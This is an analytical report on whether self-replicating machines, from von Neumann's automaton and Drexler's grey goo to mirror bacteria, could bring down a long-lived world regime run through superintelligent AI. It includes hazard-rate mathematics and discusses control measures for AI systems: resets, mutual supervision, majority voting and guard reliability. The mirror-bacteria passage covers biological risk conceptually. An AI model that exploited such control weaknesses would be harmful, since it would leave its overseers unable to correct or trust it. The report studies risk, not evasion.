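# Grey Goo, Alien Replicators and the Stability of a Superintelligent Regime

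## Self-replicating machines and the single controlling authority

A self-replicating machine, or autoreplicator (replicator for short), makes working copies of itself from the materials and energy around it. Scientists have taken the idea seriously since the 1940s, partly for what such machines could manufacture and partly because a population that keeps doubling soon becomes enormous. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The first idea comes from the engineering literature and the second from philosophy. If, in the long-term future, a single authority came to control Earth with the help of superintelligent AI (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything), could replicators bring it down?

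### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

By 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could copy itself. He asked what logical organisation is enough for an automaton to control itself so that it reproduces, as his editor Burks (1969) reports in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*. The obvious obstacle is that a machine that builds from a blueprint needs a blueprint of itself. If the blueprint is part of the machine, it has to contain a drawing of itself, which has to contain a drawing of that drawing, and so on without end.

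Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the blueprint, which is stored on a tape, twice. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in Taylor and Dorin's history of the subject, describes the three units of his design. A building unit reads the tape and constructs whatever machine it describes, a copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit runs the other two. The description stays finite because the tape describes only the machine, not itself.

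Burks imagines the machine floating on a lake among an unlimited supply of drifting parts: switches, girders, sensors, artificial hands, and cutting and welding tools. The machine reads the description of itself on its tape, picks up the parts it needs as they float past, and assembles a second machine. It then builds a new tape, copies the contents of its own tape onto it, and attaches it to the second machine. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann had his design five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

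The tape also makes heredity possible, because a copying error that leaves the machine able to reproduce passes to all its descendants. Von Neumann wanted machines that could undergo inheritable mutations and become more complex over the generations, so he set aside crystals, which also grow more of themselves.

Von Neumann showed that a self-copying machine is logically possible, but left open whether anyone could build one that works outdoors. Burks says the model's floating parts are at a higher level than atoms and molecules, so the model cannot represent the chemistry or physics of reproduction. Taylor and Dorin add that von Neumann left out fuel and energy and gave the machine no way to repair itself. Von Neumann worked out the rigorous version on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, where a single machine with its tape takes up about 200,000 squares. Nobody ran even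 a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that people have always lived among replicators, from bacteria to horses. An engineered replicator would be new.

### Drexler's replicator and grey goo

Worry about engineered replicators is older than nanotechnology. In a 1972 lecture quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. Dyson said that the technology, if used unwisely, "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster."

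The engineer Eric Drexler applied the idea at the scale of molecules in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. He described an assembler, a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A reader behind the box pulls through a tape that controls the arm's movements. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm bonds them one by one to an unfinished structure. To make the assembler a replicator, Drexler added more arms, chemical processors and a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms. The total was less than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a wide margin for error. He then assumed that the machine places a million atoms per second, close to the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules. At that rate, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium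 takes to replicate under good conditions.

If one machine and all its descendants each copy themselves once every 1,000 seconds, the population after *t* seconds is 2 to the power *t*/1,000. Ten hours contain 36 doublings, which gives about 69 billion machines. If the copies could not replicate, the original machine would have made only 36 of them in that time.

Suppose each machine has a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kg, about that of a common gut bacterium. After ten hours, the 69 billion machines would together weigh about 69 milligrams, as much as a few grains of rice. The population would reach a ton after about 17 hours and the mass of the Earth after about 37 hours, or 132 doublings.

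It could do so only with unlimited supplies of matter and energy. The final doubling alone would have to turn half a planet into machinery in under 17 minutes. Drexler remarked that his imagined bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the time required depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting mass. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes a replicator that Drexler sketched for a Stanford course in 1988, also of about a billion atoms, and gives its molecular weight as about 10 gigadaltons. That is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, one-sixtieth the mass of the machine in the example, but starting from it adds only six doublings, or less than two hours. If each doubling took a week, the same 132 doublings would take two and a half years.

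Drexler feared that replicators of this kind might escape and compete with life. Tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread on the wind like pollen, multiply faster than real bacteria, and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People who followed nanotechnology already called this the "gray goo problem." Drexler explained that the machines need not be grey or gooey. The name was meant to convey that replicators able to wipe out all life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass, and that they could outcompete living things and still be worthless. Grey goo means free-living microscopic replicators that multiply out of control and consume living things or other matter. The definition does not require intelligence, or malice on anybody's part.

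Drexler later regretted how widely the phrase had spread. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate about nanotechnology. He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that systems that don't replicate are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture at the molecular scale. If they are right, a factory owner has no reason to build a free-living replicator, but others might still want to build one and might be able to.

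### What a replicator must be given, and how large it is

The word "free-living" is important in the definition of grey goo, since many machines that copy themselves could never run wild. A free-living replicator carries its own instructions and feeds on whatever materials are around it. Freitas and Merkle describe two designs that prevent a replicator from running wild. In a broadcast architecture, the machine receives its instructions from a transmitter instead of storing them, so it stops copying when the operator turns the transmitter off. In a vitamin architecture, the machine needs an ingredient that does not occur in nature, and the operator controls the supply.

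Whether a machine is free-living depends on its surroundings as well as its design. Von Neumann's automaton could replicate unaided on a lake stocked with finished switches, but not on any real lake. Taylor and Dorin quote his remark that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad "without telling in what milieu it operates." The same applies to the vitamin architecture. A machine that cannot make its own microchips is harmless in a forest, but perhaps less so in an advanced industrial civilisation, which has many warehouses where it might find them.

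Replicators also vary widely in size. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself at each destination and sends them onward. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) explains that the probe is named after von Neumann because its theory rests on his. The early designs it reviews weighed hundreds to thousands of tons and would have set up mines and factories around gas giants and their moons. The paper instead proposes a probe of under 100 kg that could replicate 70% of its mass and would carry its microchips from home. This makes it a vitamin machine, and replication stops when the chips run out.

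Self-replicating probes were still hypothetical when Borgue and Hein wrote. They considered software one of the main obstacles, because the AI of the time could not run mines and factories without supervision. An authority with superintelligent AI would not have that problem, nor would any alien civilisation that had reached the same stage. Interest in the probes has since revived, which Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, attributes to 3D printing, artificial intelligence and commercial spaceflight. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls self-replication technology a near-term capability for humanity.

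Probes and grey goo multiply in the same way, but each generation of probes takes far longer. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe needs a century to reach a star ten light years away, so each generation takes at least that long, however quickly the factory there builds new probes. Borgue and Hein cite an estimate that such probes could number in the millions across the Milky Way after about half a million years. That growth is much slower than a bacterium's, but half a million years is a small fraction of the Galaxy's age, which is more than ten billion years.

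### Bostrom's singleton

The second idea, the singleton, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level." The agency's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, which for Bostrom include taxation and the allocation of territory.

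The definition covers more than world government in the usual sense. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone else to threaten. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have converged on the same basic values, or in which one self-enforcing moral code has spread to everybody. All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as halting an arms race that no single country dares to leave.

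A singleton also doesn't have to be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policies by vote. A superintelligent machine in this role might do little beyond enforcing a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost impossible to notice from day to day. A singleton that leaves its inhabitants free to run their own laboratories faces a different threat from replicators than one that has closed them all. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He did not assume that it would be good, and he warned that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

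Read strictly, the first of Bostrom's two powers means that a singleton can prevent any threat to its existence. An authority that falls to grey goo therefore either never was a singleton or had ceased to be one, so the definition alone settles whether replicators could overthrow a singleton. The substantive question concerns an authority that has the second power but may or may not have the first. Such an authority controls Earth in every ordinary sense and has no human rival. This report calls it a regime if superintelligent AI runs it, or if people run it through such AI, and counts the machines that enforce its decisions as part of it. Whether a regime can also prevent every threat is a factual question, largely about physics and engineering.

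Bostrom also says that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe, but only if they were too far apart for causal contact. A regime might therefore fail to be a singleton because of neighbours it has never detected. "Within reach" also depends on how long one is prepared to wait. A probe at a tenth of the speed of light covers a thousand light years in ten thousand years, so a government that means to last for a million years would have to consider distant neighbours that one planning by the decade could largely ignore. Ellery applies Bostrom's term to the technologically superior civilisation that prevails when several exploring the same galaxy come into conflict over resources.

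Replicators differ from the threats political thinkers usually consider. A rebel or a rival state has aims, so a powerful enough authority can find out what it wants, bargain with it or deter it. Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough to stop internal challenges. Mind control would be useless against mindless replicators, but surveillance might work if it could detect objects the size of a bacterium.

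A replicator that emerged inside a regime's territory could start in any laboratory and might double in a quarter of an hour, but it would have to consume matter that the regime already controls. One from outside would probably take centuries or longer to arrive, but it might bring the resources of many star systems and a design that nobody on Earth had ever seen. Could an authority without a human rival hold out against both, and for how long?

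## What it means for a regime to be metastable

A ball balanced on a hilltop is unstable, because the slightest nudge sends it rolling away. A ball at the bottom of the deepest valley around is stable, since it has nowhere lower to go and always rolls back. A ball in a shallow hollow partway up a mountainside is metastable. After a small push it settles again, but a push over the rim sends it down the mountain. Physicists call the height of the rim above the floor of the hollow the barrier. *Network resilience* (2020) uses the same picture for ecosystems, which even a moderate disturbance may tip into a different state if the hollow is small.

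A regime is metastable if it can recover from small disturbances but not from every large one. It might put down riots, rebuild after earthquakes and clean up a hundred escaped replicators, and still fall to an outbreak that spread too far before anyone noticed. Almost everything is metastable in this sense, so the term is of little use unless we also know how large a disturbance could bring the regime down and how often disturbances that large occur.

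### Random shocks, enemies and outbreaks that grow

The best-understood case is a particle that the molecules around it jostle at random. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the mathematics. The average time before the particle escapes is roughly

C × exp(H/ε)

where H is the height of the barrier, ε is the strength of the noise, and C depends on the shape of the landscape. If the barrier is ten times the noise, the exponential factor is about 22,000. If it is twenty times the noise, the factor is about 485 million. If a regime's troubles were all of this kind, a modest investment in safety would buy an enormous amount of time.

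Unlike a random disturbance, an enemy's attack can be aimed at a weak point. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, define two measures of resilience that can differ greatly. Basin stability is the probability that a system returns to normal after a random disturbance. The minimal critical shock is the size of the smallest disturbance that could prevent it from returning. Suppose the ball is surrounded by a high wall with one low gap, one degree wide. A push just strong enough to clear the gap will fail 359 times out of 360 if its direction is random, so the basin stability against such pushes is 99.7%. But an enemy who knows where the gap is will succeed at the first attempt. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) likewise notes that a push above the minimum size may still fail unless it points towards the nearest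 part of the rim.

Berglund explains that when the noise is weak, escapes concentrate at the lowest point of the rim, because every higher route is far less likely. These escapes happen by luck after a very long wait, whereas an enemy who has studied the rim can go to its lowest point on the first day. A regime that estimated its safety from its record of accidents would therefore be too optimistic about attacks.

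A regime's success against small shocks doesn't show how large a shock it can survive. Morr and colleagues warn that measures of how a system responds to small disturbances, such as how fast it settles, can miss significant changes in its resilience to large ones. A regime that clears up every minor outbreak within an hour may still be unable to contain a major one.

The analogy also breaks down because an outbreak of replicators grows after it starts, whereas a push does not grow after it lands. Suppose the regime can destroy up to one kilogram per second of the previous section's hypothetical machines, which have a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kg and double every 1,000 seconds. The barrier is then a population mass of about 1,440 kg. Below it, the regime destroys the machines faster than they multiply, and the outbreak dies out. Above it, the population keeps growing until it runs short of food. If nobody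 interferes, the descendants of a single machine reach the barrier in just under 17 hours. Destroying replicators a thousand times faster would raise the barrier to 1,440 tons, but the population would reach that mass less than three hours later. A higher barrier therefore adds only a few hours against an unnoticed outbreak, although it multiplies the time a regime has against random jostling.

### From the barrier to a hazard rate

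The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per year that a regime still standing will fall. It combines how high the barrier is with how often something clears it. The probability that the regime survives to time *t* is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

The integral is the risk accumulated so far. For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, its accumulated risk over that time must be at most about 0.105 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.9), so the hazard can average at most about 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or roughly one in ten billion.

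That is a very demanding standard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity. If a regime's annual risk of ending equalled that upper bound, its chance of survival would fall to 90% after only about 92,000 years.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. It holds for Berglund's jostled particle, which in effect makes repeated attempts to escape, each with the same tiny chance of success. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, calls such a process memoryless, because the time remaining does not depend on the time already elapsed. With a constant hazard of 10⁻⁴ a year, a regime has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 37% chance of lasting 10,000, and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000. The regime is certain to fall eventually,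 however small the constant hazard is.

It can have a permanent chance of survival only if the hazard keeps falling, and falls fast enough. Suppose that

λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + t/T)²

with λ₀ = 10⁻⁴ a year and T = 1,000 years. The risk accumulated by time *t* is then λ₀T × t/(t + T), which never exceeds λ₀T, or 0.1. The chance of lasting for ever is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, and half of all the risk the regime will ever face comes in its first thousand years. Without the square, the hazard would still fall towards zero, but the accumulated risk would grow without limit and the regime would be certain to fall. The table compares the three cases, all starting from 10⁻⁴ a year.

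| Hazard rate | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₀ (constant) | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| λ₀/(1 + t/T) | 79% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| λ₀/(1 + t/T)² | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A regime that is certain to fall eventually can still last a very long time. The one in the middle row, for example, has a one in four chance of lasting a billion years.

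Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why the hazard might fall, using a model in which it depends on a civilisation's technology. New technology may be dangerous, but it can also bring better protection, and a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety. If the civilisation stagnates, the hazard stays above zero for ever and catastrophe becomes certain. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that humanity's risk will drop to a very low level after a few dangerous centuries. At a constant risk of 20% a century, humanity could expect only four more centuries on average. Thorstad also finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today to combat risk will still exist, or have descendants, millions of years from now. A regime would have to be such an institution, so anyone who expects its hazard to keep falling needs to explain how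 it would last that long.

A regime's age would provide some evidence of how long it will last. Ord considers a constant hazard of unknown size, where every value from zero to some maximum is equally likely at the start. Something that has lasted a long time then has about an even chance of lasting as long again. Ord stresses that survival makes it more likely that the hazard was low all along, but doesn't make the thing any more robust. A regime that had stood for 10,000 years without meeting an alien probe would have learned little about whether it could defeat one.

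### Bostrom's claim of perpetual stability

Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" depends on its ability to stop internal challenges. But hazards from separate causes add up, so even perfect internal security would not reduce a regime's external hazard.

The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) objects that some threats may be impossible for any agency to prevent. It defines an inevitable threat as one that will eliminate an agency whatever the agency does, even if the agency can delay it. A universal inevitable threat would eliminate every possible agency in this way. The candidates are mostly ways the universe might end, such as heat death, when no usable energy remains, or a Big Rip, in which the expansion of space tears everything apart. Another is vacuum decay. If empty space is itself metastable, a bubble of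 lower-energy vacuum could form and spread at the speed of light, destroying every agency in its path.

The objection is correct that if even one of these threats is real, no singleton can be perpetually stable in the literal sense. But heat death is so remote that it hardly matters to a regime planning for a billion years. The objection also doesn't apply to replicators that somebody builds. According to the post, no agency can bring about a universal inevitable threat, because the agency could have refrained, and so the threat would not have been inevitable for that agency. This rules out both grey goo from a laboratory and a swarm launched by an alien civilisation. Yet the swarm could still be inevitable for one particular regime, if it arrived with more force than the regime could ever have assembled. It would then destroy the regime, even if some other agency could have prevented it.

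### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes a much more detailed case for long-lasting regimes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that, given AGI, people could build an institution that would probably pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It claims that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. Replicators cast much more doubt on some of its premises than on others.

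The first premise is that the institution can preserve its goals. It could store them digitally, together with whole minds able to interpret them, and start a fresh copy of one of those minds whenever a hard case arose. If it keeps several copies of the data, the chance that random damage changes most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. It can make computations reliable in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and taking the most common answer, an approach Forethought traces to von Neumann. This premise looks solid, and replicators don't threaten it directly, but the regime would still lose the record of its goals if they destroyed every computer that holds it.

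To prevent that, Forethought proposes keeping redundant copies of the institution's data, AI systems and supplies across the Earth, and eventually across space, so that no local accident could destroy them all. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions can do worldwide damage, mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years, but an AI civilisation could survive this on nuclear power or stored energy.

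*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows how powerful redundancy can be. Suppose data is stored on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year. Every year the owner replaces any failed drives and adds one more, so the data is lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. The data then has about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But this calculation assumes that the drives fail independently. If there is any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys them all, such as a giant comet, the chance of lasting forever drops to zero.

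A replicator could destroy all of a regime's sites at once. Suppose a regime has ten sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in a given year, and can rebuild from any survivor. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 10⁻²⁰. Adding a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an outbreak that would consume every site raises that to about one in a million, roughly ten thousand times the average yearly hazard that a billion-year regime can tolerate. More sites of the same sort would not reduce this risk if the same outbreak could reach them.

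An escaped replicator can also begin as a local accident and become a worldwide catastrophe, a danger that Forethought's discussion of disasters largely leaves out. Forethought does consider accidental self-copying in software, and expects error correction and supervision to make it very unlikely. For physical replicators, Eubanks's analysis suggests that a regime should make the copies of itself as different as possible, by placing them far apart, giving them different sources of energy, and making them able to tolerate different conditions. The regime could do this without giving its copies different goals. Copies on other planets would help most, at least against a replicator that cannot cross space.

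Forethought next assumes that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems would far outnumber everyone else, so the institution could assign one to watch each person if it had to. Forethought calculated that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's, and the price was likely to fall. Anyone plotting against the institution would probably have to take many suspicious steps, and the institution could learn from each mistake it noticed.

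This works well against a person trying to build a replicator, because that person needs equipment, materials and time. It works less well once the replicator is loose, because surveillance of people does nothing to contain it. In the earlier example, even a thousandfold advantage in destructive power gave the regime less than three hours. The regime can learn from an accident only if it survives, and the accident might start in one of its own laboratories, among its loyal AI systems.

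Those systems have to be stably aligned, which means they must keep pursuing the institution's goals. Forethought is less confident that this can be achieved than that goals can be preserved or disruption prevented, but still thinks it more likely than not. A dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban any competing AI. It could test its systems in simulations, reset them often to a trusted state, have them supervise each other, and put decisions to a majority vote among many copies. Aligned systems would still make accidental mistakes, but Forethought thinks these would be exceptionally unlikely to destabilise such a robust institution. That is reasonable if the threat is a rebellion, which takes many mistakes in a row, but overlooking a single replicator may be enough to destabilise the institution.

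The half-life model in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a way to estimate how reliable a regime's guards would have to be. Ord found that AI agents' results on a set of mostly software tasks roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A guard that follows this pattern and must get through a year with 99% reliability needs a half-life of about 69 years. Ord later accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that found the failure rate falling as tasks went on, for every model tested. Those agents are now out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any guard that must not lapse even once. A regime could use several overlapping guards, so that one can catch what another misses. But majority voting only removes errors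 that differ from copy to copy. If all the guards are copies of one AI that doesn't recognise a new kind of replicator, they will all miss it.

Forethought's methods for keeping goals stable may also make a regime worse at defending itself. An institution trying to prevent its values from drifting could stop investigating new technologies and ideas, or halt progress altogether. Forethought is especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. But a stagnant regime has no obvious way to reduce its hazard. At a constant hazard of 10⁻⁷ a year, it has a 90% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion. Eubanks argues that a single intelligent system must keep getting better at predicting its environment to survive indefinitely. That may require self-modification, and no general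 method can determine whether a self-modifying program will eventually destroy itself, although proofs about particular programs are possible. A regime that avoided studying replicators to keep its values fixed would know less about those that others might build.

Forethought's main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need is cybersecurity. It suggests that a hack might cause worldwide problems in a highly centralised world but not in a decentralised one. Self-copying machines would make such a hack more dangerous. If a regime ran its own replicating factories from a central network, an intruder could send them new instructions instead of having to build a replicator.

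Alien civilisations are the one kind of hostile actor that Forethought exempts from its argument, since they could be at least as powerful as the institution at first contact. If nobody can successfully attack occupied territory, the institution could keep what it has. If invasion or destruction is feasible, Forethought considers the outcome hard to predict. In the models it cites, first contact is billions of years away, so the exception barely weakens the claim about stability over millions of years. Replicators broaden the exception somewhat, because a von Neumann probe could arrive long after the civilisation that built it had died out.

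The danger from outside may not last forever. Forethought cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies permanently out of reach. A regime that controlled all the remaining galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again, so its external hazard would drop to zero. To have a 90% chance of avoiding defeat by outsiders until then, it would need to keep that hazard to an average of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ a year, which is 1/150 of the average needed for the same chance over a billion years.

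## Whether grey goo is physically possible

Bacteria are free-living microscopic replicators, so such replicators are physically possible. But grey goo would have to be far more destructive than bacteria, and people have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone could build it.

### What bacteria already do

A free-living replicator needs energy, raw materials, a way to move, the ability to make all its own parts, instructions for making them, and enough toughness to survive damage. Bacteria meet all six requirements. In *Microbial Primer*, Cooper and Sweere (2026) describe how versatile the common gut bacterium *E. coli* is, and the table draws partly on their figures.

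| Requirement | What bacteria do | What a replicator that ate almost anything would need besides |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Burn sugars, fats and other chemicals; some species use sunlight | An outside supply, such as sunlight, wherever its food is rock or water |
| Raw materials | *E. coli* can live on a single carbon compound at 20 millionths of a gram per litre, plus dissolved nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur | Ways to break down wood, flesh, plastic and so on |
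| Movement | Swim short distances; travel far on animals, people and ocean currents | Nothing |
| Manufacturing | Make every part in water, using enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) | Nothing, unless it contains materials that cells cannot make |
| Instructions | Carry them as DNA, about 4.6 million letters of it in *E. coli* | Perhaps a longer set |
| Tolerance of damage | Repair their DNA; strains of *E. coli* grow between 8 and 48 °C and between pH 4 and 9 | Resistance to whatever people and other organisms use against it |

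Drexler's billion-atom replicator works in a bottle of prepared chemicals, so someone has already found and purified its raw materials. *E. coli*, which finds and processes its own, contains roughly 100 billion atoms. A free-living version of Drexler's machine would need extra equipment to find food and break it down, so it would probably be larger and take longer to copy itself.

### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

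Drexler thought that designed machines could outperform organisms, just as engineered products often outperform natural ones. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) quotes his warning that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could out-compete real plants and crowd the biosphere with inedible foliage.

The comparison is fair, but it leaves out how panels and leaves are made. A commercial solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity, while most crops store only a percent or two as chemical energy. The panel comes from a factory that depends on mines, furnaces and power stations, whereas a leaf grows from air, water and a few minerals. Engineered products do so well at single tasks partly because they don't have to reproduce. An aircraft that had to carry the equipment to build copies of itself would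 fly less well. Drexler's argument therefore depends on a manufacturing method that fits inside a microscopic machine and makes better materials than a cell can.

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, argued that no such method exists. He wrote in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control every atom near the site of a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to the finger and stay attached.

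Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the exchange that followed. Drexler replied that his assemblers have no such fingers. They would position reactive molecules rather than single atoms, and the atoms in a molecule stay bonded without being held. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

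Smalley then raised a different objection. If an assembler works like an enzyme, he said, it needs water and cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things produce wood, flesh and bone, but not steel, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. If an assembler works without water, it relies on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries."

Drexler answered with what he called machine-phase chemistry, in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together at chosen points instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid. Most unwanted reactions would never happen because the molecules involved would never meet. He calculated that, with suitable ingredients, a device could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction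 but rarely the desired one, because many atoms have to move in the right way and a robot arm controls only a few of their movements. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

The dispute is about how long that list is. Drexler had calculations but no working device, so he could not show that it was long. But Smalley's claim about water looks too strong. Drexler pointed out that chemists already make diamond and carbon nanotubes by chemical vapour deposition, which builds up solids from a gas. This shows that useful chemistry can happen without water, though not that a machine could build complicated structures this way. In a letter of June 2004, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs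 water.

Even if Smalley was right about everything, his argument does not rule out grey goo, because it allows for replicators that work in water, as bacteria do. He thought these would have many vulnerabilities and limitations, such as being unable to make steel, but a replicator doesn't need steel to consume a forest.

Nobody has settled the matter by building an assembler. Umbrello and Baum wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that atomically precise manufacturing, the assembly of materials with every atom in its intended place, did not exist and might not be feasible. They saw ribosomes as a proof of principle and scanning tunnelling microscopes, which can move single atoms, as an important step. As far as is publicly known, that is still roughly the case in late 2026. Moving atoms one by one is far too slow for practical replication, since assembling the billion atoms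 in Drexler's replicator at one atom a second would take about 32 years. According to Cooper and Sweere, nobody has assembled a living organism from its component molecules either.

### Why evolution has not produced grey goo

Sceptics also have an argument from evolution, which does not depend on the details of chemistry. Bacteria have been competing for more than three billion years, and some double nearly as fast as Drexler's replicator. If a microbe could devour everything, one should have evolved by now. None has, so something about food, energy or competition may make such a microbe impossible.

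This is good evidence against any design that closely resembles existing bacteria, but much weaker evidence against designs that evolution could not have reached. Suppose that bacteria have divided 10⁴⁰ times in the Earth's history, and that any particular mutation has a one in a billion chance of occurring at each division. A design that needed four particular mutations at once would have turned up about 10,000 times. One that needed five at once would have had about a one in 100,000 chance of ever turning up. Evolution can accumulate thousands of changes if each one helps, or at least does no harm, but it cannot cross a gap where all the intermediate forms die. An engineer can cross such a gap by changing a thousand parts of the design before building anything.

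Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that something like grey goo has happened at least twice, at the origin of life and in the great oxygenation event. The second began roughly 2.4 billion years ago, as photosynthetic bacteria began filling the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive.

Neither precedent comes close to Drexler's scenario. The first living things had no competitors. The oxygen took many millions of years to build up, which gave other organisms time to adapt. The bacteria also changed the planet through a waste product rather than by turning it into copies of themselves. Still, the bacteria show that a microbe can overturn the existing order of life on Earth.

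### Mirror bacteria

A laboratory might be able to create a mirror bacterium, an organism that evolution almost certainly could not produce from existing life. Many molecules are chiral, meaning that they come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every chiral molecule. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse even one of life's complex molecules, let alone all of them at once.

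A mirror bacterium would grow just like the original if it had mirror-image food. It would interact very differently with other organisms, because organisms recognise one another largely by the shapes of their molecules. Viruses, the most common cause of death among bacteria, could not reproduce inside a mirror cell because its machinery could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow the cell, but their enzymes could not digest most of it.

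Immune systems would have similar trouble. The body's first line of defence detects bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, and most of those receptors would not fit the mirror versions. Antibodies could in principle bind to a mirror bacterium, but the body usually makes them only after the first line of defence has detected an invader and immune cells have cut up its proteins and displayed the pieces. Mirror proteins resist cutting. For comparison, Cooper and Sweere cite two inherited disorders that each disable a part of this system. Both cause severe infections from early in life and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment.

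Mirror bacteria would also have a serious handicap, because most natural sugars would have the wrong handedness for them. They would depend mainly on simpler nutrients that have no handedness, and would probably grow slowly. They would spread only if they multiplied faster than they died. Suppose an ordinary strain grows at 100% a day and dies at the same rate, so its numbers stay constant. A mirror version that grew at only 20% a day but died at 10% would double about once a week. These figures are invented, but they show how a slow-growing organism could spread if it had no natural enemies.

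Adamala and colleagues were 38 scientists, most of whom were sceptical about the danger at first, and some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They could not rule out a mirror bacterium that invaded many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They judged that the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but the group thought these measures were very unlikely to stop the spread.

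They also considered giving the bacteria a vitamin architecture, which would make them depend on an artificial nutrient. But they recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, because evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard and other people could make a version without it.

Mirror bacteria would be a limited form of grey goo. They would threaten a regime mainly through the people and ecosystems it depended on or wanted to protect, since they would not consume rock or plastic or affect its computers. But if the 2024 assessment is right, a free-living replicator could devastate the biosphere without exotic materials, unusual speed or any of the chemistry that Smalley thought impossible.

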